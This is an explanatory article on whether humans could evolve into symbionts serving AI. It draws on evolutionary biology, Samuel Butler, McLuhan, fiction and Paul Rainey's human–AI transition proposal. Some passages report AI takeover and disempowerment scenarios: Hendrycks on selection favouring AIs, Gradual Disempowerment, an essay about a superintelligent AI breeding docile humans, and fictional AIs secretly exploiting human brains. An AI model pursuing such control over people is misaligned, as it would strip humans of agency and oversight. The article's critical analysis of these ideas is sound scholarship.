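# Could humans evolve into symbionts that serve artificial systems?

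## What the scenario claims and what it would take

The conjecture that humans could evolve into symbionts of artificial systems holds, in its strong form, that selection for usefulness to those systems would shape human bodies and behaviour over many generations, until people could not live without the systems and did not direct them. Writers have imagined versions of this future since 1863. Since 2023, evolutionary biologists have argued in journals over whether humans and AI could form such a relationship, though they present the idea as speculation. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023) introduced a journal issue on whether people might become parts of a larger living unit, and described the field as still largely speculative.

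A symbiosis is a lasting, close association between different kinds of organism, whether it helps or harms either of them. A symbiont is one of the partners, often the smaller one. Fiction and futurism commonly use the form "symbiote", which means the same thing. Machines are not organisms, so applying the term to people and AI is an analogy, and much of the disagreement is about how far the analogy holds.

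### Dependence, subordination and heritable change

The strong claim is that humans would depend on machines, be subordinate to them, and undergo heritable changes in their bodies. Writers on the subject often conflate these, although dependence and subordination can both arise without genetic change.

People depend on a technology when they fare badly without it. Rachael Brown, who led the research behind the Australian National University's *Smartphones* (2025), argues that many users are hostage to their phones and cannot fully disconnect. Dependence can go much deeper. As *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* points out, people now rely on one another for food, tools and institutions that no small group could recreate alone, yet human societies have still not become units that reproduce.

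A person is subordinate to a system when its outputs determine what the person does. An everyday example is workplace software that tracks employees' sentiment and monitors their compliance, which Jones (2026) mentions in *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, a public lecture at Gresham College. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, expects firms that encode their routines in AI to select, train or retain staff according to how well they comply. This would change who works for the firm without changing the population's genes. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a loss of control across a whole civilisation, also without any genetic change. In their account, economies and states stop needing people as AI replaces human labour and judgement, and people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes.

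Heritable change is a shift in the genes that parents pass to children, as happened when wolves became dogs. In Live Science's *AI could shrink our brains, evolutionary biologist predicts*, Rob Brooks, an evolutionary biologist at UNSW Sydney, describes how grey wolves began to linger near humans around 30,000 years ago. People chased away or killed the more reactive animals, and genes for skittishness and aggression grew rarer. Biologists call this domestication, meaning heritable change in a population whose reproduction another party controls or strongly shapes. It can happen without anyone planning it, but when a breeder deliberately decides which individuals reproduce, it is called artificial selection. Jones also uses the word "domestication", but to describe a life of comfort in which choice narrows and dependence deepens, and makes no claim about genes.

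One way to tell the cases apart is to imagine a newborn whose ancestors lived with the machines for generations but who grows up without them. If the child turns out like anyone else, the ancestors' dependence and obedience came from their circumstances. If those traits were inherited, the child would tend to show them anyway, just as a puppy raised among wolves still grows into a dog.

### The three requirements of natural selection

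Natural selection changes a population when heritable differences between its members affect how many offspring they leave. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three requirements. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) lists them as variation (individuals differ), retention (offspring resemble their parents) and differential fitness (some kinds of individual leave more offspring than others).

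The wolves met all three requirements. Some startled more easily than others, pups took after their parents, and the calmer animals left more pups near human camps. If any one requirement were missing, the process would stop. For example, if calmness had come only from a pup's early experience of people, killing the jumpy wolves would have removed those animals but left the next generation as jumpy as the last. Biologists measure the inheritance of a trait by its heritability, the share of the trait's variation in a given population that is due to genetic differences passed from parents to children.

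The third requirement is the easiest to overlook in the human case. A talent for working with AI might bring someone promotion, wealth and a long life, but the genes behind it won't become more common unless people with that talent also have more children than others.

Behaviour can also spread through cultural evolution, which is change in learned behaviour, tools and institutions through copying and selective adoption, without genetic change. Cultural traits can pass between strangers and within a single generation. They can also run in families, which makes them easy to mistake for genetic ones. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, notes that parents often give a child a phone containing the parents' own applications and data, and calls this cultural transmission through a device.

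Lewontin's requirements do not include flesh or DNA, so machines could in principle meet them too. Evolvable AI means AI systems that copy themselves with heritable variation and so can undergo Darwinian evolution. Hendrycks argues for a looser standard, which requires only that each generation of AI resemble the one before, whoever does the copying. A system that evolves by either standard need not evolve to make use of people.

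### Aphids and their bacteria

Biologists call a symbiosis mutualism if both partners benefit, and parasitism if one benefits and the other is harmed. *Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli* treats every symbiont as having both benefits and harms for its host, so a change in the surroundings can turn a helpful partner into a harmful one or the reverse. Brooks applies this idea to social media, arguing that the platforms began as a useful way to keep in touch but came to deprive many users of sleep and company.

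A second distinction is whether a partner needs the other. Its dependence is obligate when it can no longer live or reproduce without the other, and facultative when it still can. The need may be one-sided, as *Transitions in symbiosis* notes, or mutual. A third distinction is how partners come together. In vertical transmission, a parent passes the partner to its offspring. In horizontal transmission, the offspring picks it up from peers, from the environment or, if the partner is a technology, from a common supplier.

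Such an association can leave both partners unable to reproduce alone, as it has with aphids and the bacterium *Buchnera aphidicola*. Aphids live on plant sap, which is short of essential amino acids, the building blocks of protein that an animal cannot make for itself. *Buchnera* makes them. The bacteria live inside specialised aphid cells, and mothers pass them to their young through the ovaries. According to *Aphids acquired symbiotic genes via lateral gene transfer*, aphids that lose their *Buchnera* grow poorly and become sterile, and the bacteria cannot multiply outside those cells. The same paper dates the start of the association to more than 100 million years ago, while *Repeated horizontal acquisition of lagriamide-producing symbionts in Lagriinae beetles* dates it to at least 200 million years ago.

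In that time *Buchnera* has lost most of its genes. It keeps between 400 and 600, on a chromosome about 11% the size of the one in *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium. An aphid cell supplies many of the substances that a free-living bacterium has to make, so a mutation that breaks the gene for one of them does little harm, and selection no longer removes it. The bacteria also live in small, isolated populations, where damaged genes can spread by chance. The remaining genes reflect what *Buchnera* does for the aphid. *Complete genome of the mutualistic symbiont Buchnera aphidicola AIST* reports that *Buchnera* can still make most of the essential amino acids its host needs, but lacks most of the genes for the non-essential ones.

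In the strong claim, humans would have the same role as *Buchnera*, living inside a system, performing a service for it and losing whatever the service does not require. A host can become just as dependent on its symbiont, as the aphid has on *Buchnera*.

*The evolution of host-symbiont dependence* (Fisher, Henry and colleagues, 2017) compiled experiments on 106 pairings of hosts and beneficial bacteria in which researchers had removed the bacteria and measured how the host fared. Hosts lost 52% of their fitness (measured by growth, survival or reproduction) without vertically transmitted symbionts, and 21% without horizontally transmitted ones. Vertically transmitted symbionts also had smaller genomes. The usual explanation is that partners who pass together from parent to child share a reproductive fate, which favours cooperation and lets each adapt to the other. The comparison cannot prove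 that vertical transmission causes dependence, as Fisher and colleagues acknowledge, and there are exceptions in both directions. The giant tubeworm *Riftia pachyptila* picks up its bacteria from the sea in every generation and cannot live without them. Aphids reliably inherit *Regiella insecticola* but suffer no appreciable harm when they lose it. The age of a symbiosis also did not predict dependence in the 54 cases where the team could estimate it.

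People mostly get their AI from a common supplier, which resembles horizontal transmission. Dependence could still grow, as it did in the tubeworm, but the conditions that best explain *Buchnera*'s shrunken genome are absent between people and AI.

Sometimes partners become so tightly bound that they reproduce as a single unit, as happened when free-living bacteria became mitochondria. Biologists call the result an evolutionary individual, meaning a unit that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits as a whole, so that selection can act on it. A bee colony is one, because colonies differ, produce new colonies and resemble their parent colonies. A transition in individuality is an event in which units that once reproduced separately become parts of a new evolutionary individual. Such a transition can start with a scaffold, an outside condition or rule that makes a group reproduce as a unit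 before it can do so by itself. Rainey's example is a law requiring parents to copy the contents of their AI devices onto their children's devices. The strong claim could come true without such a merger, just as dogs changed to suit people while the two species went on reproducing separately.

### Five conditions

Humans could evolve into symbionts that serve artificial systems only if five conditions held. These conditions are our own summary, and we assess each view against them in later sections.

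1. Artificial systems gain from living human bodies and have no cheaper substitute. "Gain" implies no wishes on the machine's side. It means that systems with people attached run longer or spread further than systems without them. Aphids keep *Buchnera* because sap offers no other source of what it makes. Hendrycks doubts that people would hold a comparable position for long, since beside far more capable AIs they "would not have much to offer in return".

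2. People differ genetically in traits that matter to that service. If any healthy person can do the job equally well after a month's training, selection has nothing to sort.

3. Those differences change how many children people have, in a steady direction. Pay and status count only if they turn into children. If the systems reward patience in one generation and quick reactions in the next, the effects cancel out.

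4. This lasts for enough generations. A human generation takes decades, whereas Hendrycks expects that many generations of AI could pass in minutes. The service itself might therefore change many times before human bodies had begun to adapt to it.

5. Nothing faster does the work first. People can learn new habits within a few years, and engineers can redesign a machine to suit the people who use it. Gene editing could alter bodies directly, or the systems' owners could remove humans from the task altogether. Even Brooks, who takes genetic effects seriously, thinks that culture may matter more in the near term, according to Neuroscience News.

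The strong claim fails if any of the five conditions fails. People could still become dependent and subordinate, since neither requires any of the conditions. If all five were met, people's bodies would become suited to serving artificial systems, but the strong claim goes slightly further and asserts that people would lose the ability to live apart from those systems. For that to happen, selection would also have to stop maintaining the abilities they no longer used, as it did with *Buchnera*'s unused genes.

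### Evolved or engineered

The same end state could come about by design. *Are we the wolves now*, a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how a superintelligent AI could breed people for docility, as people bred dogs. The AI in the essay could also skip the slow process of breeding and use gene editing, lab-grown eggs and sperm, and artificial wombs to engineer the people it had a use for.

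Breeding counts as evolution because it changes a population by controlling who reproduces. Direct engineering does not, even if the engineered people pass their new genes to their children. It requires the technology and control over births, but not existing variation or many generations. Evidence that human genes change slowly therefore weighs against the evolutionary scenario but not the engineered one. The distinction is harder to draw for machines. Rainey concedes in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that the boundary between evolution and design would stay blurred because AI is an artefact.

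There are four competing views of where humans and machines are heading. Rainey and Michael Hochberg think the two could merge into one evolving unit, perhaps with humans as the lesser part, in a joint article discussed in the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual*. *Are we the wolves now* argues that machines would breed humans. Brooks speculates that everyday use of AI could unintentionally change human biology over many generations, perhaps shrinking people's brains and altering or even diminishing traits they value, such as friendship and trust. Hendrycks and, on different grounds, Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would replace people, which would leave them no serving role to evolve into.

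## How writers from Samuel Butler onward imagined humans serving machines

Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in November 1859, and within a year readers were comparing evolution with the improvement of machines. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of the idea of self-reproducing machines, describes what may be the earliest such comparison. In July 1860 the American botanist Asa Gray described how people alter a boat's rig or rudder, keep the designs that work best and abandon the others. If boats could have offspring, he wrote, the offspring would inherit the alterations, as cattle do. Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer in New Zealand, later asked what this process would do to the people who built the machines.

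### The horse and the dog

Butler first took up the idea in "Darwin Among the Machines", a letter that *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed on 13 June 1863 under the pseudonym Cellarius. It reappeared after his death in his *Canterbury Pieces* (1914). He observed that machines had advanced from the lever to the engines of the giant steamship *Great Eastern*, while animals and plants had changed far more slowly. He proposed that usefulness to people does among machines what natural selection does among living things, so clocks might go extinct if everyone took to using watches.

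Butler expected people to keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, until humans became the inferior race. People would then be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He thought the machines would treat people kindly because they would need them for fuel, repairs, scrapping dead machines and helping to build new ones. He wrote that humans would always do the building, then conceded a few sentences later that machines might develop reproductive organs of their own. Machines were already making machines in 1863, and people wanted them to get better at it, so people were already working to remove the need on which the predicted kindness depended.

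Butler called this state domestication, but the humans in his letter are only fed, cared for and put to work like domestic animals. Nobody breeds them. He wrote that humans might even "improve" under the machines, without explaining how. His future humans are dependent and subordinate, but he gave no reason to think that their children would be born any different. Modern writers have since suggested what could do the breeding.

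Butler ended by calling on people to destroy every machine. If they found that impossible, he added, it would prove that their servitude had already begun.

### The argument of *Erewhon*

The fullest version of the argument is in Butler's *Erewhon*, a satirical novel of 1872 about a traveller who finds a country whose people have destroyed most of their machines. Three chapters summarise *The Book of the Machines*, the treatise that persuaded them to do it. Its unnamed author concedes that existing machines are harmless but fears how fast they are changing. Steam engines seem to lack consciousness, but this doesn't reassure him, because the whole earth once lacked it too.

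An obvious objection is that machines cannot reproduce. Butler replies that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee that carries its pollen, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. People could do for machines what the bee does for clover. An engine also doesn't have to produce a copy of itself. Each of its many parts is made by its own specialised machinery, and he compares the engine to a city or a society whose members all have different parents.

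The clover example shows that machines could have descendants while still depending on people. Hendrycks's looser standard for evolving AI also allows for this, because it doesn't depend on who does the copying. But an engineer decides a great deal about the next engine, whereas a bee doesn't design the next clover plant, so the example leaves open who would control what the machines' descendants were like.

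According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, Butler's contemporary Alfred Marshall, later a founder of neoclassical economics, described around 1867 a machine that could learn from experience and make others like itself. Accidental differences would arise among the machines, and those best at supplying themselves with fuel would stay active longest. Marshall's machines would undergo natural selection in the full sense and, unlike Butler's, would not need people to help them reproduce.

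The treatise's author also addresses the objection that machines survive only by serving human wants and so must always remain servants. He answers that a servant can gradually become a master, and gives two reasons to think this has begun.

One reason is that people depend on machines. Butler writes that if people lost all their tools, clothing and knowledge of mechanics, they would be extinct in six weeks. Steam power has also allowed the population to grow, so taking it away would be like suddenly doubling the population without adding any food.

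The other reason is competition. People who adopt the best machines prosper, and those who neglect them fall behind, become uncomfortable in various ways "and perhaps die". Everyone therefore has a motive to improve machines, even people who would prefer that all improvement stopped. This rivalry is enough to keep machines improving, though Butler presents the process as a plot by the machines, which "serve that they may rule". The argument from competition depends less on treating machines as animals than any other step in the treatise.

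It also comes closest to describing natural selection on humans, since some people die and others don't. But the deaths would change the next generation's bodies only if failing to keep up with machines was partly genetic and left people with fewer children. A hand weaver ruined by the power loom could send his children to work in the mill, where they might do as well as anyone else's. Competition of this kind changes which habits, firms and nations survive much more readily than it changes which genes do.

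Butler's treatise bases its picture of servitude on the railways and coalfields. It lists the miners, coal merchants, stokers and train drivers who keep steam engines fed, and raises the question of whether more people now tend machines than tend other people. A driver seems to command his engine because he can stop it whenever he likes, but in practice he stops where his employers have told him to, because they provide his food and warmth, just as he provides the engine's. The driver's masters in this example, however, are the people who run the railway. The treatise treats working on a machine and working for a machine as the same thing, and a reader could accept every fact in the passage and conclude that some people were subordinate to other people rather than to machines.

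In the book's best-known image, from a passage about the human body as a swarm of parasites, Butler has the author ask whether man might become a parasite upon the machines, "An affectionate machine-tickling aphid?" Some ants keep aphids and stroke them with their antennae to obtain the sugary liquid the aphids excrete. Darwin described this in the *Origin* and reported that he had tried tickling aphids with a hair himself. Butler reverses the roles, so that the aphid does the tickling. It is unclear what relationship he had in mind. A parasite lives at its host's expense, but elsewhere in the treatise the machines would stop without human labour, which makes people closer to mutualists. He never says that these human aphids would inherit bodies suited to the work.

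Near the end of the treatise, its author describes people who are willing to give in to the machines. They expect machines to treat humans well, as humans treat horses and dogs, and think the change is at least ten thousand years away. They argue that most people will accept any arrangement that gives them better food and clothing for less money, so humans have no reason to refuse this one. The author's only answer is horror at the thought that anything could surpass his race. This persuades the Erewhonians. After arguing for several years over whether to spare a type of mangle popular with washerwomen, they destroy all the inventions of the previous 271 years.

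### Machines as extra limbs

Butler also argued the other side. In July 1865 *The Press* printed his article "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "drunken night-thoughts"). In it he rejected the view of "a previous correspondent", who was Butler himself, that machines were like animals and would triumph.

On this second view, a machine is a limb that its owner keeps outside the body. A spade lengthens the forearm, a notebook holds part of the memory, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. Humans are the only animals that deliberately add to themselves, and Butler called them "machinate" mammals. Machines may be indispensable to people, but people do not serve them, because machines are their owners' limbs and not a rival race.

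Butler linked tools, which he saw as extra limbs, to inheritance in two ways, only one of them biological. He supposed that carrying sticks for millions of years gradually modified the bodies of apes so that they walked upright. But he also called his contemporaries children of the plough, the spade and the ship, by which he meant the tools and institutions that surround a person from birth. He considered the rich and the poor the main varieties of humankind because only the rich can attach a steamship to themselves. Such differences are cultural, since a poor child adopted by a banker would acquire the banker's tools.

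In *Erewhon*, a defender of machines repeats the theory but raises one serious worry. Machines might make people's powers so equal, and competition so mild, that those with weaker bodies would survive and pass their weakness on. The body might eventually become "purely rudimentary", leaving a person who was only soul and mechanism. *Babbage Meets Darwin* presents this as Butler's warning about machines, but in the novel it comes from the man who wants to keep them.

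This is the clearest account of heritable change in Butler's writing about machines. The change resembles *Buchnera*'s loss of genes it no longer needed, although human populations are far larger and less isolated. But the defender doesn't expect humans to become subordinate, because the shrunken humans he imagines would still own their mechanical limbs. Butler thus described servitude to machines and heritable change separately, and never combined them into the strong claim that selection would fit human bodies to a serving role.

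### How far Butler was joking

Some reviewers of *Erewhon* thought Butler was ridiculing Darwin, which Butler denied in a letter to Darwin on 11 May 1872. He called the theory that machines would supplant humanity "obviously absurd", and said he had developed it "for mere fun" and to show how easily a little ingenuity and distortion could make an absurd proposition sound plausible. His hidden target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which Joseph Butler, an Anglican bishop and no relation, defended Christianity by comparing it with the workings of nature. In a later letter, Samuel Butler assured Darwin that the preface to the second edition would make clear he had "intended no villainy by the machines".

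These denials may not be the whole story, because Butler admired Darwin and was anxious not to offend him. He also kept returning to the idea, publishing an enlarged version of the 1863 letter in a London paper in 1865 and then rewriting it for the novel. Readers still disagree about his intentions. A web page on the letter, *darwin among the machines*, reports that the historian Lewis Mumford took everything in it seriously except the final call to destroy the machines.

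Butler was more consistent in his view that machines are extra limbs. In his 1901 preface to *Erewhon*, he recalled that this view had led him to the theory of his book *Life and Habit* (1877), which he still considered quite sound. He probably held some version of the extra-limbs theory and enjoyed the domestication theory mainly as a performance.

Whether Butler was joking does not settle whether he was right, and his point about competition holds either way. But his stated purpose is a useful warning for this subject, because wolves, aphids and mitochondria are analogies for what might happen to people. An analogy can be vivid even when the causes that produced the original case are missing from the new one.

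### McLuhan and the bee

Almost a century later, the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan also compared people to bees, which allow plants to reproduce and evolve new forms. "Man becomes, as it were, the sex organs of the machine world," he wrote in *Understanding Media* (1964), and in return the machine world gives people wealth. He did not regard this as a prediction, since he remarked elsewhere in the book that humans had always played this part. In 1969 he called the relationship inherently symbiotic.

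The sentence comes from a chapter called *The Gadget Lover*, in which McLuhan combined the two pictures that Butler had contrasted. He argued that every technology extends some part of the body, as the wheel extends the foot and electric media extend the nervous system, but that people who use an extension also serve it. An executive constantly adjusts to his clock, so McLuhan called him its servomechanism, an engineering term for a device that corrects itself in response to signals.

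In one sentence, McLuhan compared people both to the sex organs of machines and to the bees that pollinate plants. The bee is the better comparison, because a bee is a separate creature that visits flowers for food and raises its own young, just as people have children whether or not their machines have successors. A sex organ is part of an animal and has no descendants except the animal's, so if people resembled sex organs, they and their machines would already form a single reproducing individual.

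The bee comparison implies that machines can multiply and diversify through the actions of another species, which can benefit without understanding what it is doing. It also implies that people influence which machines multiply, since flowers that bees ignore set less seed. It does not imply that machines change human heredity. Flowers can shape bees over many generations because a bee that is better at gathering nectar and pollen can raise more young. For machines to shape humans in the same way, people with a genetic talent for spreading machines would need to have more children as a result. McLuhan mentioned wealth as the reward and did not discuss children.

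He wrote that technology "perpetually" modifies people, but he was describing changes in their senses rather than evolution. Radio, for example, strengthens hearing at the expense of sight, and television changes the balance again, with different effects in different cultures. A child born into a house without either would not inherit these changes.

### Five stories and their mechanisms

Fiction has filled in details that Butler and McLuhan left vague. George Eliot's "Shadows of the Coming Race", a chapter of *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), imagines people wasting away beside machines that no longer need them. In "Man Remakes Himself", a chapter of Olaf Stapledon's future history *Last and First Men* (1930), giant brains redesign their servants. In Dan Simmons's *Hyperion* (1989) and its sequels, a society of AIs called the TechnoCore secretly exploits human brains. In the film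 *The Matrix* (1999), machines farm people for energy and keep their minds occupied with a simulation. C. M. Kosemen's *All Tomorrows* (2006) follows humanity's descendants through hundreds of millions of years, as first aliens and then machines remake them.

| Work | Who selects or engineers people? | What do the machines or masters gain? | Do bodies change by heredity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Shadows of the Coming Race" | Nobody | Nothing, once they can maintain and reproduce themselves | Probably; bodies degenerate through reliance on machines |
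| *Man Remakes Himself* | The Great Brains | Food, labour and an army | Yes, through engineering of a hereditary caste |
| *Hyperion* novels | Nobody; the AIs use brains as they find them | Computing power | Not through this use |
| *The Matrix* | Machines control reproduction but do not appear to select for traits | Energy | The film shows no such change |
| *All Tomorrows* | Alien and machine conquerors | Servants and living tools, in the machines' case | Yes, through engineering |

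Stapledon's story comes nearest to the strong claim, although its masters are not AIs. The Great Brains are living human brains, the later ones housed in concrete towers some forty feet across, with electric pumps for hearts and chemical factories for digestion. An earlier human species, the Third Men, builds the first of them and then serves them. Once that first Brain matures, it outclasses the scholars who used to answer its questions, and they become its clerks and bottle-washers. The species as a whole sinks into menial work much more slowly, by imperceptible steps. The Third Men's bodies have not changed at this stage, and they can still rebel. When the Brains order the slaughter of all useless animals, most of the Third Men refuse, and they realise they can kill their masters by cutting the power cables or withholding food.

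The Brains are saved by chance. Long before, a religious sect had bred a caste of supposed spirit mediums who were really just extremely suggestible, a trait their children inherited. By adding organisms that allow telepathic control to this stock, the Brains produce a race of perfectly obedient slaves. Within months its soldiers have killed all the other Third Men except a few the Brains keep for experiments.

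In Stapledon's story, the masters need living servants, the servants differ by heredity in a trait that matters, and somebody controls which of them survive. Butler's comparison of humans to horses and dogs lacked these conditions. Butler's 1863 letter treats the machines' dependence on people as a reason for the machines to be kind. Stapledon added a motive that Butler had overlooked, since dependence also makes the masters vulnerable to a strike and so gives them a reason to alter the workers. But the Brains mostly use engineering and massacre, so little of the change resembles slow evolution in response to everyday service.

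Eliot's machines have no such need. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, her narrator expects machines to take over unskilled work first and intellectual work later, while the people who rely on them grow "pale, pulpy, and cretinous" and finally die out. The defender of machines in *Erewhon* worried about a similar mechanism. But Eliot's humans do not become symbionts, because their altered bodies are of no use to the machines.

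In Simmons's novels, people travel instantly between worlds through portals, and the AIs that run the portals use the travellers' brains for their own computations. The travellers don't know they are providing this service, and any healthy brain will do, so selection has nothing to favour. The AIs also disagree about whether to continue the arrangement. TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki, sums up the factions' positions as spare, kill and "don't kill right now", and calls the relationship only nominally symbiotic. It could end as soon as the AIs found another source of computing power or one faction won the argument.

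The machines in *The Matrix* have far more control, because they grow every human in their power plants and could breed people for docility. Their first simulated world fails because human minds reject a life without suffering, and whole "crops" of people die. The machines rewrite the simulation instead, which is quicker than changing the humans. The film's weakest point is its premise that the machines keep people for energy, since a body gives off no more energy than it takes in as food.

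Kosemen's aliens, the Qu, remake humanity largely out of religious conviction, and many of the creatures they produce serve no practical purpose. Designers like the Qu can therefore reshape a species for reasons that could never play a part in natural selection. Much later, a people descended from humans replace their bodies with machinery, destroy almost all their biological relatives, and redesign the survivors as servants. Their victory is as much a conquest of some people by others as a takeover by machines.

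### Stories as hypotheses

A story can describe a mechanism in enough detail for someone to test it. Stapledon's mechanism requires a heritable difference in suggestibility, masters who cannot manage without human labour, and control over who lives and reproduces. Geneticists can measure how heritable a trait is, and economists can study whether machines still need people for a given job. Following Butler's argument about competition, demographers could investigate whether people who are slow to adopt new machines have fewer surviving children and, if so, whether the difference has any genetic basis.

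The stories don't provide evidence about such questions. Stapledon's suggestible caste passes on its character because he wrote it that way, and the Great Brains need servants because the plot requires them. The similarity between several authors' imagined futures isn't evidence either, because they may not have arrived at them independently. Butler suspected that Eliot had "cribbed" *Erewhon*. *Babbage Meets Darwin* suggests she could easily have had the idea on her own, but she too had read the *Origin*, within days of its publication, and was working from the same analogy.

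## The case that humans and AI could merge, with humans as the lesser part

Paul Rainey, a biologist at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology in Plön, Germany, has proposed that a known evolutionary process could turn people into parts of a larger unit. He argues that humans and AI could come to reproduce together, so that natural selection would favour whatever helped the pair, even if the human partner lost independence. He published the idea in 2023, developed it with Michael Hochberg of the University of Montpellier in 2025, and revised it in 2026. The strength of the case depends largely on whether children would inherit their parents' AI, and the versions differ on this point.

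### Fraternal and egalitarian transitions

Life is organised in nested layers, which Rainey compares to a set of Russian dolls. Chromosomes carry genes, cells contain chromosomes, bodies consist of cells, and in a few species, such as honeybees, bodies form colonies that act as units. Each outer layer arose through a transition in individuality, but the inner layers can still evolve in ways that harm the outer ones. Cancer, for example, arises when a body cell has a mutation that lets it divide without limit and so leave more descendants than its neighbours.

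Biologists also use "major transition" more broadly, for changes in how living things store and pass on information, with language as the usual human example. Claims about AI often switch between the two meanings. The announcement of ProSocial World's *Evolving AI*, a Harvard meeting in October 2026, presents AI as a major transition of the same kind as the first cells and human language. AI might well match language in importance without making people parts of a larger whole, so Rainey's claim is narrower and more demanding.

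He distinguishes two kinds of transition in individuality. A fraternal transition joins units of the same kind, as when dividing cells stayed together and became multicellular bodies. An egalitarian transition joins unlike partners, as when two different microbes formed the first complex cell. Despite the name, the partners in an egalitarian transition may not end up with equal power.

In a fraternal transition, the difficulty is explaining how a group of cells comes to reproduce as a group. Heredity then follows fairly easily, because a new group founded by one cell from the old group will resemble it. When the partners are of different kinds, the difficulty is heredity, because each partner already reproduces, but separately and at its own pace. Suppose one strain of microbe does unusually well with one strain of another species. If its offspring pick up their partners at random, the successful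 combination disappears in the next generation and selection cannot build on it. The partners need joint heredity, meaning that the offspring of a pair must inherit the pairing as well as the parts. Genes gained this by becoming attached to the same chromosome, and the two microbes gained it when one ended up living inside the other.

Rainey thinks a fraternal transition among humans is close to impossible. Societies differ from one another, but unlike beehives, they do not leave daughter societies that resemble them. He compares one society displacing another to grey squirrels displacing red ones in Britain. A government could in principle assign people to closed groups, ban migration and marriage between them, and split the successful groups in two. But individuals would gain by breaking such burdensome rules, so the rules would need constant policing. He sees much better prospects for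 an egalitarian transition between humans and AI, which would require little more than copying data.

### Sixty wells of bacteria

Any account of how groups become a new kind of individual risks being circular. Biologists normally explain complicated abilities such as reproduction by natural selection, but selection cannot act on groups until the groups reproduce. Scaffolding avoids this problem because outside conditions cause the groups to reproduce at first. Rainey's example from nature is a pond where bacteria can reach the oxygen at the surface only by clinging to reeds. Each reed holds a separate mat of cells. When a mat grows heavy and collapses, cells drifting from a surviving mat start a new one on the empty reed. The mats therefore vary, die and leave offspring, although the cells have no ability to form a body.

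Rainey illustrates scaffolding with two partners using an experiment by Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell. They put equal numbers of two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* into 60 small wells on a plastic plate. The strains were identical except that one glowed green and the other red. Each well was a separate community, and a community with a balanced mixture looked yellow.

Every 48 hours, the experimenters chose 30 of the 60 communities to reproduce. They used each chosen community to start two new wells on a fresh plate, with a sample of about 100 cells for each well. In one version they chose the communities closest to yellow, and in a control they chose at random. They ran both for 35 cycles.

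Green cells grew faster and took over in the control, but both colours survived in the selected lines. As an illustration, if faster growth multiplied the ratio of green to red by 1.2 in each cycle, there would be about 590 green cells for every red one after 35 cycles, and a sample of 100 cells would usually contain no red at all. But a random sample of 100 cells from a balanced community will usually include between 40 and 60 red ones, and the wells that happen to start with extra red cells finish closest to yellow. By choosing those wells every time, the experimenters could keep red cells in the community despite their slower growth.

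The communities therefore evolved as units even though neither strain tended to stick with the other. Rainey expects such a tendency to evolve if selection continues. He imagines that at first only one offspring community in ten closely resembles its parent. If a mutant red cell interacted with green cells in a way that raised this to one in two, its communities would soon replace the rest. In mathematical models, such interactions evolved and kept the mixture stable even after the modellers removed the scaffold.

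The plate experiment shows that outside selection can hold two partners together, but the evidence that they would then stay together without it comes from models. The experiment also used two nearly identical strains of bacteria to represent unrelated partners, and Rogers and McConnell decided both which communities reproduced and what the offspring received. A law about AI devices would control only what offspring receive.

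### A device for every child

Rainey proposes that the scaffold for humans be the law on copying parents' AI devices for their children, plus a rule that everyone must have a device. The software would differ between people because it adapts to its user, and a child's software would resemble the parents'. If its advice about health, money or partners affected how many children people had, some combinations of person and software would leave more descendants than others. The pair would then meet all three of Lewontin's requirements, even though the device could not copy itself and nobody had altered a human gene.

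At first, the device would depend on its owner more than the owner depends on it. Rainey expects selection on the pair to make the human dependent too, and rapidly, though how quickly human biology can change is a separate question. He also considers which parent should pass on the software. Judging by mitochondria, which most animals inherit only from their mothers, one parent would probably work best. If both parents passed on mitochondria, competition between the two lineages could harm the offspring, and damaging mutations would be harder to stop.

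Hammers also affect their owners' survival, and craftsmen pass on their designs, so it is fair to ask why AI should be special. Rainey accepts much of the comparison but answers that AI learns from its user and responds immediately, so each partner can keep adjusting to the other. This is a good reason to expect close interaction, but it does not make the software any more heritable than a hammer, which a parent can at least leave to a child unchanged.

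He worries more about misuse than about the transition happening by accident. A state or religious group could alter what passes from parent to child to bias the behaviour of whole generations towards its own goals. The people who controlled the copying would then hold the power, with the AI as their tool.

### One AI that coordinates everyone

Bownds (2025), in the science blog post *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, reproduces the opening of Rainey and Hochberg's 2025 article in *PNAS*. The article turns from family devices to an AI spread across the whole world, "diffuse in structure, nonreplicating, yet unified in function". This system would advise people and mediate between them in every institution, learning from them and shaping them in turn. Economic competition could favour such a system even if no one designed the whole of it.

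C C (2025), a contributor to the forum Scivillage, posted further excerpts under the same title, in which Rainey and Hochberg compare a merger of humans and AI to the complex cell. The AI would be an information centre coordinating human behaviour, memory and decisions, and humans would supply reproduction, energy and bodies. They concede that the comparison is imperfect because the cell came from two lineages that had each reproduced independently, whereas people build AI, as they built up language and agriculture.

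The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) calls the idea speculative but lists some early signs. AI already affects people's choice of partner, their careers and their access to education. People train the AI that then influences them, and those who rely on it for memory and decisions may find it increasingly hard to manage without it. These signs show influence and dependence, but none involves a human–AI unit that reproduces. Banks and postal services have had comparable effects on their customers without becoming part of a new organism.

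Selection also needs several individuals that differ, and a single worldwide AI with everyone inside it would have no rivals. Bownds reads the article as describing something less unified, in which different AI systems spread through different cultures and the resulting hybrids compete. Selection would then have different hybrids to act on. But a culture can expand at another's expense without producing offspring, as Rainey pointed out in 2023 with his example of squirrels.

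### AI as something humans made

Rainey's 2026 article, *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, discusses the fact that humans made AI. In an autogenic transition, a lineage itself produces a new component, which then becomes part of what parents pass to offspring. Most things a lineage produces do not lead to such a transition. A duplicated gene remains part of the organism, and a tool or a language changes how people live without forming a new individual with them.

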